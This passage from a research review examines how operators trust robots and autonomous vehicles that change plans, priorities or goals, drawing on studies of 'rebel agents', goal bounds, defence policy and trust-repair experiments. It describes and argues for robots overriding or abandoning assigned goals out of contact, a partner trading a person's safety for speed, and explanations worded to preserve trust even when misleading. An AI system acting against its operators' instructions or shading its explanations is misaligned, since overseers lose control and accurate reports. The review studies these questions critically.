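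An operator can't discuss a plan with a submerged vehicle, so the rounds of discussion have to happen before launch. The planner could show the operator what it would do in the expected conditions and also with a strong current and a low battery. An operator who saw a route across the marine reserve would probably remember to forbid it.

### Inferring wishes from interruptions

Operators also reveal what they want by how they react. In *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014) built a robot controller that uses those reactions. An "inverse trust" measure estimates how far the operator trusts the robot, whereas most computational measures of trust estimate how far an agent should trust someone else. The robot then adapts its behaviour to earn more trust. Floyd and colleagues note that one operator may want speed while another wants the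 robot to keep well away from obstacles, and that the same operator may switch when the cargo is hazardous. A robot could ask, but the operator may be too busy or too far away to answer.

The estimate is a running score over the n commands since the robot last changed its behaviour:

Trust = w₁ × cmd₁ + w₂ × cmd₂ + … + wₙ × cmdₙ.

Each cmdᵢ is +1 if the robot completed the command and −1 if it failed or the operator interrupted it. The weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so interrupting the robot because it hurt someone can count for more than interrupting it because it was slow.

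1. It chooses a speed and a clearance, meaning the distance the robot tries to keep from obstacles, and carries out commands with those settings.
2. If the score reaches +5, it treats the settings as trustworthy and stops searching. Between −5 and +5, it carries on and keeps counting.
3. If the score falls to −5, it rejects the settings and records how long they took to fail. It treats a slow failure as closer to what the operator wants than a quick one.
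4. It compares its record of failures with those from earlier searches. If a similar search ended in success with settings it has not yet rejected, it tries those.
5. If there is no such search, it goes back to the rejected settings that lasted longest and changes them as little as possible to reach an untried combination.

The operators in the test were three programs that took turns ordering a simulated wheeled vehicle to drive between two points in a city. Each run was expected to take no more than 15 seconds. The speed-focused program interrupted a late run with 95 per cent probability and a run with a collision with 5 per cent probability. The safety-focused program reversed these probabilities, and the balanced one used 95 per cent for both. The vehicle could choose from 400 combinations of 20 speeds and 20 clearances, and each program ran 500 trials. The table gives the average number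 of combinations the vehicle tried before choosing one, with and without the memory of earlier searches.

| Simulated operator | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Safety-focused | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Balanced | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| One of the three at random | 14.6 | 1.6 |

The settings the robot chose made sense. It always ended at 3.5 metres a second or faster for the speed-focused program, with at least 0.4 metres of clearance for the safety-focused one, and with both for the balanced one. *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, a companion paper by Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, reports on a robot without the memory. There, a clearance of 0.9 metres never satisfied the two programs that cared about speed, because it led the robot through a gap so narrow that it had to slow down. At 0.8 metres the robot had room to spare, and at 1.0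 it took a longer but easier route. An operator writing down their wishes in advance would be unlikely to foresee this.

Real operators may not behave like these programs. Floyd and colleagues cite work by Kaniarasu and others in which a similar score, based on how often operators warned the robot or took manual control, closely matched the operators' answers to trust surveys. That supports using interruptions as a sign of low trust, but it does not show that a robot can identify why someone interrupted. The controller is built on the assumption that operators rarely interrupt because their own goals have changed, so if the ship recalls the survey vehicle because a storm is coming, the controller counts the recall against whatever the vehicle was doing at the time.

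The score also measures what an operator tolerates, which may differ from what serves them. The speed-focused program lets 95 per cent of a fast robot's collisions pass, so the controller will almost certainly label the robot's behaviour trustworthy even if it hits something on every run. If an operator overtrusts the robot, it will not learn to become more trustworthy.

An operator's silence causes even more trouble, because the robot counts every completed command as approval. Suppose an operator interrupts a certain behaviour 80 per cent of the time when they see it, and all weights are 1. If they watch every run, the score falls by an average of 0.6 per command and reaches −5 after about eight commands. If they see only one run in four, they interrupt just 20 per cent of runs, so the score rises by an average of 0.6 per command and the robot adopts the behaviour after about eight commands,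 even though the operator dislikes it. Designers could count a completed run as approval only when the operator was able to watch, but a vehicle that works under water would then have almost nothing to learn from.

These tests also kept the goal fixed, so the robot learned how its operator liked it to drive but had no chance to learn when the operator would want it to stop driving and do something else.

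### Agents that refuse

In *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues argue for "rebel agents" that may reject, revise or protest against a goal they are given, because obedience would be a mistake in some situations. For example, a robot carrying one end of a box should stop if it detects a hazard behind the person at the other end. Two teammates may give an agent conflicting goals. A goal may also need more battery power than the agent has left, break a rule of the task or require harming someone.

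Others see refusal as part of what makes a machine trustworthy. Abbass and colleagues call refusal an important requirement for trust when the machine has information that an order breaches a critical condition, such as the law. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, write that a machine may need to recognise a person's mistakes and challenge their decisions.

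Dannenhauer and colleagues describe a delivery drone whose operator tells it to drop off a package and come back. The direct route crosses a lake. In one version, the drone goes around the lake because its software rates flying over water as dangerous, which the operator doesn't know. The operator wanted a direct flight but never said so, so the drone rebels but there is no record that it did. In another version, the operator knows that the drone avoids water, but a fire blocks its path, so it takes a detour, runs low on fuel and flies home over the lake. In the last version, the drone comes across a car crash, abandons the delivery and airlifts the driver to hospital. They acknowledge that present-day drones may not be able to do this.

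The obvious objection to letting a system reinterpret orders is that the operator can't be sure what an order will do. Dannenhauer and colleagues concede that rebellion makes an agent less predictable, and conclude that any agent that can rebel should also be able to explain itself. They also expect that operators who know an agent can rebel will suspect rebellion whenever it does something odd. For example, the drone's detour around the fire was ordinary replanning, but an operator watching from a distance could think it had gone to fetch a second package.

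An operator who thinks the vehicle turns back too readily might also compensate by overstating the survey's importance or understating the danger. The software would then be using inaccurate information, and its decisions about when to refuse orders would get worse.

How serious this is depends a good deal on when the agent rebels. If it refuses an order on the spot and gives a reason, the operator can rephrase the order, insist on it or send another vehicle. If it changes its goal mid-mission while out of contact, the operator can do none of these. An explanation afterwards may help the operator decide about the next mission, but it comes too late to change the outcome of this one.

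An agent that rejects a goal as unachievable would ideally prove that no acceptable plan exists, but Dannenhauer and colleagues note that this is generally not feasible. They suggest that the operator and the agent explore alternatives together, with the operator proposing plans that the agent may have missed. Their paper contains an argument and an example but no experiment, so it doesn't show whether a well-explained refusal raises or lowers an operator's trust.

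### Setting bounds on goal change

Operators can keep some of the benefit of a flexible system and still know what an order will do if they agree beforehand how far the goal may change. In the goal reasoning notation β(s, g) → g′, this means restricting the new goal g′ to a set the operator has approved, and limiting where and when the system may pursue it.

| Bound | Example for the survey vehicle | What the ship can count on |
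|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay inside the box, whatever the goal | Where to look for the vehicle |
| Time | Surface by 17:00, finished or not | When to start worrying |
| Permitted goals | Map, wait for slack water or come home | A short list of reasons for an odd track |
| When to ask | Ask before giving up more than five lines, and come home if no answer arrives in ten minutes | What the vehicle will do if the link fails |

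When an operator forgets something, a list of permitted goals is safer than a list of forbidden ones. The vehicle may pursue a goal the operator forgot to forbid, which is often worse than going without one they forgot to permit. Confining the vehicle to a tight area also protects against oversights. If the operator had confined it to a corridor around its approved route, it would have stayed out of the marine reserve even though nobody had thought of the reserve. The drawback of such limits is that a drone permitted only to deliver, wait or return will fly past the car crash.

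Rules about when a vehicle should ask its operator need a default for when nobody answers, and the right default depends on the situation. Returning home works if the vehicle has enough battery to get there. Stopping in place might be safe in open water but not in a shipping lane.

Software can enforce bounds like these during a mission. Lyons and colleagues describe proposals to build constraints into an autonomous system as "run-time contracts". The system keeps checking its behaviour against them, adjusts it to comply and reports back to the operator. A contract covers only what somebody wrote into it, but operators can at least read it before launch.

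US policy on autonomous weapons sets similar bounds. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is meant to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. Under the January 2023 version, testing must show that a weapon completes its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off, which is usually the safe default for a weapon, or get further input from the operator. The directive also requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

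Other parts of the directive are less specific. When the U.S. Department of Defense issued that version, it announced that designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators decide whether to use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a U.S. government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level that fits every case. An operator could not tell from that phrase alone whether a weapon may switch from one permitted target to another without approval. The primer also notes that the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not restrict a survey vehicle.

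The January 2023 version is the latest one confirmed to be in force, but on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rapid revision could put US and allied personnel at risk, and asked what would offset any cuts to testing or to human judgement. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

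Congress may write part of the wording into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the bill became law in that form, the department would have to meet this requirement even if a new directive left the phrase out.

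## Experiments in which a robot leaves the agreed plan

When a robot leaves its planned route, the person working with it has to decide whether it has broken down, found a better way or changed its priorities. Several experiments have studied this decision by teaching people a plan, having a robot depart from it and then asking how much they trust the robot.

In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Kox (2025) uses "trust violation" to mean any behaviour by a machine that lowers a person's trust in it. The machine may perform poorly, do its job in a way the person doesn't expect or understand, or act on priorities that conflict with the person's own. Most research concerns poor performance, but unexpected methods and conflicting priorities matter more for machines that revise their plans and goals.

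"Trust repair" is anything the machine does to limit or reverse a loss of trust, such as explaining itself or apologising. Kox notes that a fall in trust is often a sensible response to bad performance, and that repair is useful mainly when people trust the machine too little. Most of these experiments measure whether trust recovers, but few can show whether the recovery is warranted.

### A detour across a dry riverbed

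Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, studied an unexpected but reasonable change of route. Their 82 participants, mostly university students, each accompanied a four-legged robot on a virtual military mission. The pair had to reach a drop zone before a helicopter arrived with supplies. The robot's job was to find the fastest safe route, while the participant followed close behind and counted red and blue barrels, which stood for possible bombs.

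Participants first saw a map and a video of the route, which crossed a river by bridge. The researchers told them to follow it strictly because the helicopter pilot was using the same plan. In a training mission, the robot kept to the route. In the main mission, it left the route early, at a point from which nobody could see the river, and headed for a shortcut across the riverbed.

For half the participants, the robot gave spoken updates during both missions. When it turned, it announced that it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up. For the other half, it said nothing in either mission. When the pair reached the river, a message on the screen gave the outcome. Half of each group read that they had crossed and arrived two minutes early. The other half read that the riverbed had not dried fully, that quicksand had blocked the crossing and that the mission had failed.

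The researchers asked 11 questions about the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity during three pauses in the main mission and again at its end. They averaged the answers, which were on a scale from 1 to 7, to measure the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

| | Before the detour | Just after the turn | Before the outcome | After the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all participants | 5.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
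| Explained detour minus silent detour | Not significant | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Success minus failure | – | – | Not significant | 1.6 |

Ratings of the robot that explained itself held steady through the turn. The silent robot's ratings must therefore account for nearly all of the average fall, which implies that they dropped by about 0.9 points. The gap between the two robots' ratings then narrowed from 1.2 points to 0.8 by the end of the mission.

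The outcome had about the same effect whether or not the robot explained itself, although Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to soften the effect of a failure and silence to make it worse. If the two effects add up, the final ratings were roughly 5.7 for an explained success, 4.9 for a silent success, 4.1 for an explained failure and 3.3 for a silent failure. The outcome affected the final ratings about twice as much as the explanation did. The robot that succeeded in silence did at least as well as the one that explained itself and failed, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

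The effect of the outcome may be slightly overstated. Participants who would later read of a success already rated the robot's benevolence higher before the detour, when their mission was still identical to the others. Some of the 1.6-point effect is therefore probably due to chance.

Ratings of the robot's ability and integrity followed much the same pattern as the overall score, but the detour and the explanation barely affected ratings of its benevolence. This makes sense for replanning, because the robot was still trying to reach the drop zone and participants had little reason to doubt that it was on their side. The spoken updates did not add to participants' reported workload or make them worse at counting barrels.

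### Preserved trust is not calibrated trust

The explanation kept trust from falling, but the experiment can't show that it brought trust closer to the level the robot's performance warranted. Everyone in the explained condition heard the same message, and for half of them it was wrong because the river had not dried up enough to cross. A message that comes before every detour, good or bad, is no evidence that a particular detour is good, according to the Bayesian test of a justification described earlier. Yet just after the turn, the explained detour received ratings 1.2 points higher than the unexplained one.

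Some of that reassurance may have been reasonable. A robot that leaves its route without explanation might have a faulty navigation system, and a message about a faster route makes that less likely. But no robot in this experiment had such a fault, so the researchers couldn't check whether the explanation helped people tell a deliberate detour from a fault.

The experiment also provides no success rate for such detours, so nobody can say whether a rating of 4 or 5 was closer to the truth. Each participant saw a single detour, and the researchers decided whether it would succeed. A lower rating for the silent robot could even be well calibrated. Participants had received a plan and heard that the helicopter pilot depended on the route, but the robot, whose goal was in effect to find the fastest safe route, abandoned the planned one without telling its partner.

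Participants had no veto either. They depended on the robot for guidance and it did not wait for them, so even someone who would have refused to cross the riverbed had to go there. The ratings therefore measure an attitude and provide little evidence about reliance. Kox and colleagues suggest that this dependence could have influenced trust, because people with less confidence in their own abilities tend to accept a machine's advice more readily. They propose follow-up studies in which the participant supervises the robot and can choose how to respond.

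*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants choose, in each trial, whether to let a robot deliver medicine on its own or drive it by remote control. The researchers set the robot's chance of success at 75 per cent, so they can compare participants' choices with the robot's actual reliability. After a failure, the robot offers a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The robot's lapses are failed deliveries, however, so the experiment would need to include some sound but surprising detours to test trust in a robot that changes its plan.

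Another difficulty with the riverbed experiment is that the silent robot lacked both a voice and an explanation. Kox and colleagues answer that the spoken updates made no difference during training, when the robot kept to the plan, which is a good reason to doubt that the voice alone raised trust. But the robot might have kept people's trust by announcing that it was about to turn right, without giving a reason, and no group heard such an announcement.

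### Which explanations help

*Explanations and trust* (Lyons, aldin Hamdan and Vo, 2023) provides some evidence that the reason for leaving a plan matters. The 148 participants watched online videos of a robot on an urban search-and-rescue task. The robot followed its planned search path in the first video and left it in the second. The human and the robot debriefed after each search, and the researchers compared four ways for the robot to explain the deviation.

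Trust and ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity all fell after the deviation. The explanations that best limited the fall gave the reason the robot had left its path and emphasized its awareness of its surroundings. The riverbed message similarly gives a reason based on something the robot had detected.

Participants also shifted responsibility from the human to the robot after the deviation. This fits the idea of delegation as a space of agreed behaviour. While the robot follows the plan, the people who made it share the credit or blame, but a departure looks like the robot's own doing. In practice, an operator who feels less responsible for a detour might check it less carefully, or might want to take back control. The participants only watched videos, so the experiment can't show which is more likely.

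*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment with a similar finding, a navigation task by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directive. Trust recovered most when the robot attributed the departure to external factors and least when it cited a failure of integrity.

Designers who choose messages by how much trust each preserves will therefore favour those that attribute a change of plan to the environment. Such a message is useful when a dry river or a blocked corridor really caused the change, but misleading when the cause was a faulty sensor or a badly chosen priority. A robot that misreads its surroundings could also give this message by mistake, as the riverbed robot in effect did whenever its detour failed.

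The wording of an explanation can also make people overconfident in their own understanding. In *explanation styles for trustworthy autonomous systems* (2023), online participants watched short videos of robots on an inspection task. Adding the robot's earlier actions to an explanation increased trust and helped people keep an accurate picture of its behaviour, but only if the explanation also described the circumstances. Some explanations without that context left people with misplaced confidence. This study comes closer to testing calibration than the riverbed experiment because it compared people's confidence with how well they understood the robot. However, people who understand why a robot turned can still misjudge whether turning was wise.

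### When explanations make no difference

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, found no effect of explanations on trust. Sixty participants worked with a robot in a partly collapsed building, built in the video game Minecraft. The robot searched for victims while the participant watched its live video and marked victims and structural changes on a map. A researcher secretly controlled the robot and communicated by text.

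Before the missions, the robot and the participant went over a planned route. In each of two missions, the robot then met four new openings, which gave it another way into a room, and four blockages. The researchers compared four conditions:

- The robot explained each departure without being asked, and answered further questions.
- It explained only when the participant asked.
- It explained only when asked, but the training had encouraged the participant to start conversations.
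- It never explained, and answered any request by apologising that it could not help.

Average trust was moderate and did not differ between these conditions or between the two missions. The small groups probably don't fully account for the lack of a difference, because Chiou and colleagues planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, and the explanation in the riverbed experiment had a larger effect than that.

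A more likely reason is that participants could usually see why the robot had changed course, because the live video showed the blocked doorway or the hole in the wall. In the riverbed experiment, by contrast, nobody could see the river when the robot turned. Chiou and colleagues also point out that their robot and its partner had the same goal, and that explanations may matter more when goals could differ.

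If visibility is the reason, explanations are most useful to an operator who can't see what the robot has sensed. Operators of underwater vehicles often can't, but the vehicle may be unable to send an explanation until after the detour.

The result also helps assess whether participants' trust was calibrated, because the researchers knew in advance that the robot would make no mistakes. In their view, high trust would have been appropriate. Participants reported only moderate trust, even when the robot explained everything. Chiou and colleagues suggest that participants, who spent less than an hour with the robot and reported a heavy workload, had too little time to reconsider their trust.

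Unprompted explanations may still have helped with the task. Participants marked changes to the building more accurately when the robot volunteered explanations than when they were trained to ask questions and the robot waited to be asked. This is weak evidence, though, because the overall difference among the four conditions was not significant.

In the riverbed paper, Kox and colleagues endorse two ways to handle a detour besides explaining it, both suggested by Lyons, aldin Hamdan and Vo. The robot could ask permission before it does something unplanned, or the team could agree beforehand on when the robot may act alone. Only the second would work for a vehicle that has lost contact.

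### Harm by mistake and harm by choice

In all the experiments described so far, the robot kept the goal its partner expected. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) concerns a robot with different priorities. It compares harm that a robot causes by mistake with harm that results from a deliberate trade-off.

The 44 participants were students, nearly all Dutch. Each acted as a scout who had to inspect an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible. A partner with a sensor for explosives led the way. The partner was a robot for half the participants and a human soldier for the other half. Someone in the next room controlled both. Participants with the human partner met this person on arrival, while the researchers let those with the robot believe it was acting on its own.

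At the start of each mission, the partner steered the scout safely around an explosive. After the partner's next instruction, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. It did no damage but was meant to startle the participant and lower their trust. The partner then gave one of two explanations. In the error version, it admitted that it had advised the scout badly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the choice version, it said it had picked the quickest route because the team was losing time. In both, it acknowledged that it had exposed the scout to danger. Every participant did two missions and heard a different explanation in each, with the order varied.

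The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with human and robot partners combined.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
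| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The error explanation raised all three ratings. Benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, while ability recovered a little over a third of its loss. The choice explanation raised only ability, left integrity about the same and lowered benevolence by another half a point. This difference in pattern had an effect size (η²) of 0.173, which is usually considered large. Whether the partner was human or robotic made almost no difference (η² = 0.001).

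The increase in perceived ability after the error explanation is odd. A sensor too weak to find one explosive will probably miss the next one too, so the explanation gave participants a reason to expect more failures. Some of them seem to have blamed the sensor while still thinking well of the partner using it. Separating the two makes sense for a soldier holding a detector, but much less for a robot whose sensor is part of its body. Someone walking behind the robot who makes this distinction could overtrust it.

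The fall in benevolence ratings after the choice explanation is easier to defend, because participants had learned that their partner would put speed ahead of their safety, and a benevolence rating should reflect that. Kox and colleagues similarly suggest that both explanations may have improved trust calibration by revealing the partner's limits or priorities. A designer who judged explanations only by whether they restored trust would count this one as a failure.

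The error and choice explanations differed in more than the cause they gave. The error explanation admitted failure, which may have worked as an apology, while the choice explanation defended the decision. Apologising for the choice might have repaired more trust, and defending the error might have repaired less. Participants also gave lower ratings in their second mission than in their first, whichever explanation came first, though varying the order should have kept this from favouring either one.

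The sample was also small for detecting complicated patterns, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. Soldiers might judge the trade-off less harshly than students, since their training may teach them to put the mission first. As in the riverbed experiment, participants had to stay with their partner. They liked the partner less after the choice explanation, but their stated willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly.

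The participants had never told their partner to put their safety first. Their orders mentioned both thoroughness and speed, and it probably seemed obvious that a guide around explosives would prioritize safety. They learned from the choice explanation that the partner did not share this assumption. Kox and colleagues suspect that learning this only after the explosion caused some of the harm to trust, and expect that stating the priorities before the mission would have reduced that harm.

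### A robot that is busy helping someone else

A robot's deliberate choice to leave the plan does not always cause lasting damage to trust. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because, out of the players' sight, it was helping a bystander leave the building. It came back after 30 seconds.

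Half the players received only the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot could not come because it first had to help someone evacuate. Players rated their trust in the robot nine times during the game, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

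Giving players a reason for the refusal did little to prevent the initial fall in trust. Players who received a reason then regained almost all the trust they had lost, while those who received none regained only about half. Webb and colleagues suggest that the first drop is an emotional response to the refusal, and that people weigh the reason later.

In the riverbed experiment, by contrast, an explanation stopped trust from falling at all. The riverbed robot's detour took nothing from participants at the time, while the firefighting robot refused help that players needed. The firefighting game also avoids one weakness of the riverbed design. Both of its groups received a message, so the presence of a message can't explain the difference in recovery, although the message that gave a reason was also longer and more polite.

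The evidence for recovery is weaker than the table suggests. Players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game. The average score fell by 6.35 points among players given no reason and by 5.79 points among those given one. These falls are almost the same size, so the questionnaire is weak evidence that the explanation helped, although the researchers draw that conclusion because only the first fall was statistically significant. Some individual answers do support their conclusion. Ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose among players who received the reason and fell among the rest.

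The scout's partner and the firefighting robot both put something ahead of what the person with them wanted, and both said so. Saying so made the scout's partner seem less benevolent, but it seems to have improved players' view of the firefighting robot's integrity. This is probably because most people would agree that a person trapped in a fire comes before their own request, but few want a guide to risk their safety to save time.

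If this is right, explaining why a robot changed its route helps operators see that it is still serving their goal, while explaining why it changed its priorities lets them judge whether they agree with the new ones, and they may not. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two experiments used different tasks and scales, and the scout faced an explosion while the firefighter faced a delay.

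### When it happens again

The firefighting robot refused only once, but a vehicle that replans may surprise its operator many times. Trust seems harder to repair after repeated surprises. Webb and colleagues cite work by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot violated people's trust several times. None of the repair strategies (apology, denial, promise or explanation) fully restored people's trust in the robot's integrity.

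Robot failures also affect people's behaviour. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on delivery and information tasks. After one failure, 90 per cent were willing to give it a task again, but after two, only 63 per cent were. The paper recommends that a robot switch to a more cautious mode after repeated errors, for example by asking a person to confirm its next step. Optimistic participants tolerated a single error and cared little about apologies, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct its behaviour.

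A robot's partner may lose trust in it after repeated changes of plan, even when each change is sound. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect with software agents. Participants read records of an agent's work over a simulated week and rated their trust on days 2, 4 and 7. Some agents did correct work but did not respect the user's wishes about how far to act on their own initiative. Trust declined when this happened repeatedly, and a return to the preferred behaviour did not always restore it. One participant saw no major harm in the result but trusted the agent less because it had not done things as requested. Outcomes mattered a great deal in the riverbed experiment, but good outcomes may not sustain trust indefinitely if a system keeps ignoring instructions.

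Fully repairing trust may be the wrong aim. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues for trust "satisficing", or keeping trust high enough for the team to carry on. This also reduces the risk of overtrust. The paper proposes that trust changes gradually as well as in sudden drops, and that it depends partly on whether people can direct the robot's choice of tasks and goals. None of the experiments on detours, trade-offs or refusals let participants do this, so they can't show whether such control would have made an unexpected decision easier to accept.

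### How far a changed priority stands in for a changed goal

A limited search of work published up to November 2026 found no experiment that measures a partner's trust before and after a robot abandons its assigned goal for a new one. It also found no direct replication of either experiment by Kox and her co-authors. Recent studies still tend to look at failures. For example, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) examines robots that freeze, plan badly or fumble a grasp, and how people respond when the robot is aware of its failure. Its participants considered planning and grasping failures about equally severe.

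The closest evidence therefore comes from the experiments with the scout's partner and the firefighting robot. Both concern how a robot ranks its goals, which is part of what a goal reasoning system changes. They show that people can think a robot is competent and still object to its priorities. This supports the earlier point that a single trust score is too coarse for a system that changes its goals.

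The scout's partner is an imperfect substitute for a system that changes its own goals, because its priorities may never have changed. It might have prioritised speed from the start, and the explosion only revealed this. If so, participants learned that they had misunderstood their partner, rather than seeing it respond to new circumstances. An operator may more readily forgive a vehicle that gave the survey high priority until it detected a threat than one that always gave it low priority.

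The firefighting robot changed its priorities only among goals within the team's job. Players could easily see why it might rescue someone before fighting a fire. If the goal were less familiar, the operator would also have to judge an ability the robot had not yet shown.

A change of goal also makes the outcome harder to interpret. In the riverbed experiment, success affected the final ratings more than the explanation did, and everyone agreed on what success was. A survey vehicle that returns undamaged with half a map has failed at its original goal but achieved its new one, and operators might rate it by either. If they use the original goal, they will count a sound decision to retreat as a failure, and a vehicle that is better at recognising danger will lose their trust more often.

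The people in these experiments also kept working with the robot towards the original objective. The firefighting robot returned within half a minute, so players could watch it help again before they gave their final ratings. An operator whose vehicle has abandoned its survey would have to decide whether to launch it on another mission before getting any such reassurance.

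## Experiments with planners that keep rescheduling several vehicles

In most of the experiments described so far, a robot left its plan a few times at most and its partner couldn't stop it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead had each operator supervise four simulated vehicles at once. A planner offered new schedules as often as every 30 seconds, and the operator could reject them.

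### One operator, four vehicles and a veto

Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, describe a set-up in which an operator directs two uncrewed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft from a simulated command centre. The vehicles search an area of land and water for hidden targets and follow the ones they find. Only the operator can identify a target as hostile, friendly or unknown, or approve a missile launch. The operator can also mark places on the map for the vehicles to search.

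The operator and the software share the scheduling. The operator approves a list of tasks but can't assign a task to a particular vehicle. The vehicles divide the approved tasks among themselves and may swap them later without the operator's approval. When the software finds a schedule it scores higher than the current one, a button can turn green and a tone can sound. The operator can then compare the two schedules and accept, reject or modify the new one. Until the operator decides, the vehicles follow the last approved schedule.

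The operator can therefore veto what the vehicles do, but not which vehicle does it or what route it takes. In the MIT papers, an operator "replans" whenever they open the comparison, even if they then keep the old schedule. "Review" is a clearer word, since the software does the replanning.

### The cost of being asked

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, compared prompting operators to consider new schedules every 30, 45 and 120 seconds. The software could have produced schedules more often, but the researchers limited the rate to control the workload. Rapid replanning made operators busier and the team of vehicles less effective.

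*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) reports that at least a third of operators ignored the prompts, which came at set intervals, and that about 35 per cent found the planner frustrating. Operators who followed the prompts performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them.

This could be a penalty for undertrust, but people who ignored the prompts were not necessarily leaving the planner alone. Cummings and colleagues warn about operators who disregard its requests and force rapid reviews of their own. In the 120-second condition, operators generally couldn't wait for the next prompt. They might have acted out of distrust of the current schedule, boredom, or trust that the planner would come up with something better. The researchers also didn't assign people to follow or ignore the prompts,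 so capable operators may have found it easier to keep up with them.

In the follow-up by Clare and colleagues, 29 people could set the interval between prompts themselves, from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. Each did three 15-minute missions, with starting intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. They changed the interval in 54 of the 87 missions, but it tended to stay near its starting value. The starting interval did not affect their workload or how often they reviewed schedules. But they found fewer targets, and tracked them for less of the time, when it was 30 seconds. The frequent prompts may have distracted people even when they didn't respond, though the experiment isn't enough to confirm this.

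One suggested way to handle a robot's detour is to have the robot request the operator's permission. This suits a vehicle that rarely leaves its route, but a planner that finds a better schedule every few seconds could keep its operator too busy to judge each change properly.

### Letting operators set the planner's priorities

The planner compares schedules with an objective function, a formula that scores each one. In its simplest form, the score of a schedule π is

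score(π) = w₁x₁(π) + w₂x₂(π) + … + wₙxₙ(π),

where each x measures something the designers care about and each weight w says how much it counts. Designers usually fix the weights in advance. Changing them during a mission re-ranks the goals, so an operator who can do this controls a modest kind of goal change.

Clare and colleagues tested two versions of this control. In one, operators chose a single variable for the planner to optimise. In the other, they could choose any combination of variables, weighted equally. Operators rated their performance and confidence higher when they could combine objectives. They also changed the objectives less often, and had more spare attention and better situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what was happening in the mission. Mission performance did not differ significantly between the two versions.

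The drop in interventions is weak evidence of greater trust. Operators limited to one objective have to keep switching between finding new targets and following old ones, while a combined setting can cover both, so they may have intervened less because they had less need to switch. Confidence also rose without a matching rise in performance. Operators may have been too doubtful before and become better calibrated, but having control could equally have made them feel more effective than they were.

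An earlier experiment by Forest and others, which the same paper describes, shows why operators might want this control. Six people planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft, and in some versions of the interface they could adjust five weights. They were encouraged to maximise the value of the targets and minimise mission time. By those two measures, they produced the best plans with an interface that did not let them adjust the weights. But they said afterwards that they had also considered other things, including how much risk they would tolerate. They gave the highest ratings to the interface that gave them the most control, and trusted its solutions more.

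The weights let the operators give instructions that nobody had asked them for. Whether these instructions made the plans worse depends on whether the stated goals were the only ones that mattered. Designers might trust a planner scored only on target value and time, but an operator who also wants to avoid losing aircraft might not.

### Priming trust before a mission

Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, tried to change operators' trust before their missions began. The 48 participants were students and researchers at MIT, and each did two 20-minute missions. After training, 16 of them read six favourable remarks about the planner by earlier users, 16 read six unfavourable ones, and 16 read none. During the missions, participants rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7 every two minutes in an on-screen window. Clare later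 published the results with Cummings and Nelson Repenning.

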